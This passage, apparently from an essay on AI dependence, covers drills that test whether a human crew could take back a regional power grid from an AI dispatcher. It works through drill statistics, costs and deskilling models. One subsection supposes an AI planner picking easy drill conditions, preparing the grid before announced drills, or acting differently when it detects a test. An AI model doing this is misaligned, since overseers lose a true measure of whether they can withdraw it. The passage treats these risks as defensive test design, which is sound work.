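| With what chance of success? | At least 0.9 |
| What happens after a failure? | The region connects no new equipment to the AI until the crew passes. After a second failure, the AI hands some plants back to human control. |

The ban on rival AI makes this a test of full withdrawal. If the region only wanted to be able to change suppliers, it could allow a competitor's system, and the crew might need far less skill.

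The region should base the 80% standard on what people could tolerate. At that level, if essential services use 20% of the electricity and keep their full supply, the remaining customers would share the shortfall and each lose power for about six hours a day. If officials set the standard only after seeing that the crew could carry just 65%, they would be tempted to decide that 65% was enough.

The crew needs to repeat the test as the plan proceeds, because its members retire and the grid changes. Repeated tests also help estimate the crew's chance of success, but yearly drills do this slowly. A crew with a 75% chance of passing each drill would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance was at least 90% would take 29 consecutive passes. Monthly simulator exercises could provide that many in under two and a half years, and occasional live drills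 could check that the simulator resembles the real grid.

A failed test should trigger action while the region can still fix the problem. If training a new dispatcher takes five years, a test that detects only the loss of the last competent crew comes five years too late. The region could set a warning level at, say, 90% of demand and start recruiting when results fall below it.

### Two plans with the same exit clause

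Suppose the region is choosing between two plans. Both include an off switch, six months' notice and complete manuals, so both would pass a formal check. They would also get similar scores on a measure such as relative reachability if that measure covered only what the AI could bring about. The first plan keeps 20 dispatchers who work without AI and holds a drill every year. The second lets the old crew retire and holds no drills, so its figures below are what a test would have found if one had been run.

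| Year | With a crew and drills: dispatchers | Demand they can carry | Without: dispatchers | Demand they can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| 4 | 20 | 88% | 30 | 60% |
| 7 | 20 | 76% | 12 | 20% |
| 10 | 20 | 85% | 0 | Almost none |

The first plan fails in year seven because the region has connected thousands of batteries that the crew doesn't know how to manage. The region stops connecting new ones, and battery owners complain. Engineers give the batteries a simple fixed schedule to follow whenever the AI is off. Three months later, the crew passes a repeat test at 83%. Under the second plan, the region would have had the same problem without an occasion to discover it.

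This doesn't settle which plan is better value. In the earlier example, the AI had a 0.2 chance of proving harmful, going back would avoid a loss of 50, and a fallback with regular drills cost 8. Suppose those figures cover ten years and the harm is equally likely to appear in any of them. If the drilled crew's chance of success stays at 0.9, the option to return is worth 9. If the chance under the second plan starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 a year, to zero in year ten, the option is still worth 4.5, because the region can go back fairly easily in the early years at no extra cost.

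The crew and drills therefore add 4.5 in value for a cost of 8, so the region would do better without them. If the avoidable loss were 100 instead of 50, they would add 9, and they break even at a loss of about 89. The case for drills is also stronger if harm is more likely to appear late, when the second plan offers little chance of return. The region can use a reversal test to learn what the crew and drills would provide, but it must still decide whether the danger justifies the cost.

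### What a successful drill can miss

Most drills are partial. A crew might run a tenth of the grid for four hours on a mild night, which is weak evidence of whether they could run the whole grid for 14 days, as people tire and equipment starts to break. A larger live drill would be more informative but could itself cause a blackout. The 1986 Chernobyl accident happened during a test of whether a turbine could briefly power the reactor's pumps if outside electricity failed. Drills also take staff away from other work and may reduce output, so organisations have reason to keep them small.

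Advance notice makes a drill easier. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies in a simulator, some presented as in training and others unexpectedly. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied more. An organisation that knows the date of a drill can also bring in its best people or cancel their holidays.

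A good result in a drill may depend on the last generation that learned the job before the AI arrived. Ten years of successful drills could end when six of those people retire together. It helps to require that newer recruits make up half the crew and to report their results separately.

A single organisation's drill also can't show what would happen if everyone wanted to leave at once. In the ECB's data, half of banks' spending on critical external services went to 30 providers. If one of them failed, many banks might turn to the same alternative, and each bank's exit plan might work only if the others didn't switch too. The region has a similar problem with neighbours that must accept its hand-made schedules. Joint drills can test some of this. NERC's standards require regional coordinators to hold two restoration exercises a year, to which they invite grid and plant operators. But such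 exercises can't reproduce the competition between firms or states that puts anyone who stops using AI at a disadvantage.

#### When the planner sets the test

If the AI system that proposed the grid plan also designs the drill, it may choose the conditions it can predict best, which are probably the easiest for the crew. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If the dispatcher knows about the drill and tries to keep the risk of a blackout low, it will charge the batteries and start spare plants beforehand. The crew then takes over a much safer grid than it would in an emergency.

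A system can also behave differently because it detects a test. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The official test measured the cars accurately, but under conditions the manufacturer could predict.

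Forecasts have the same weakness. If the planner estimates that a human crew would succeed nine times in ten, the region is relying on the planner to judge how safe it is to trust the planner. The region can compare earlier forecasts with actual results, but forecasts that were accurate for small drills may not be accurate for a full withdrawal.

People independent of the system and its supplier should therefore set the standard, choose the date by lot and keep the date secret from the system. They could base the starting conditions on the worst days on record. Designing a demanding test would be much harder if nobody outside the supplier understood the grid well, so the region needs to retain some expertise even to test whether a reversal would work.

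### Keeping people in practice

Simulations suggest several ways to keep a return to working without AI possible. In Park and colleagues' simulation, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. In another simulation, periodic AI failures raised capability 2.7-fold because they forced people to practise. Planned shutdowns could have the same effect with less damage.

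These are relative gains, and they don't say how much skill would be left. In the model's equation for capability, that depends on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn. If people always do 20% of the work themselves, their capability settles at the following levels, where 1 is full expertise:

| Forgetting rate divided by learning rate | Lasting capability |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 |
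| 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 |

So the same rule could preserve most of a skill or almost none of it. Nobody has measured these rates well enough to choose the right share for dispatchers.

How the region divides manual practice among its staff also matters. Under Lambiotte's learning rule, with equal rates of learning and forgetting, average skill eventually equals the share of work done without AI. If everyone worked by hand one day in five, everyone's skill would settle at about 0.2. If a fifth of the staff always worked by hand, they would become full experts and the rest would have no skill. The second arrangement gives the region a crew it can use, and it fits Lambiotte's finding that skill matters more among people who work without AI. Real dispatchers may retain more from short, regular practice than this simple rule implies. A permanent manual crew could also offer poor career prospects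 and deter ambitious recruits.

Faster relearning could partly replace a standing crew. The region could keep a few instructors, a good simulator and working consoles, and train others when needed. It could test this by retraining a few out-of-practice dispatchers each year and timing how long they take to pass. The test would measure relearning time, which the studies of deskilling did not measure, and would cost less than keeping everybody ready. But this arrangement only helps if the region can wait for the training to finish.

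Requiring a fixed share of work to be done by hand gets more expensive, relative to using AI for all of it, as AI improves. If AI lets one person do the work of ten, doing 20% of tasks by hand multiplies the labour needed by 2.8. If it lets one person do the work of a hundred, the multiple is about 21. A firm with competitors could hardly afford that, so the rule would come under most pressure when people had become most dependent. Requiring a set number of practice hours per person would avoid this problem, particularly if people could practise in a simulator. The burden is also lighter in work such as electricity dispatch, where the crew's wages are small compared with the value of the electricity.

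Even a cheap fallback is an easy target for budget cuts, as the Fogbank pilot plant was. The region could protect its crew by writing the crew's funding into the supplier's contract and publishing the drill results. It could also halt new connections after a failed drill, so that battery owners waiting to join the grid would want the crew to pass. Some owners would press the region to train its dispatchers better, and others to make the drill easier.
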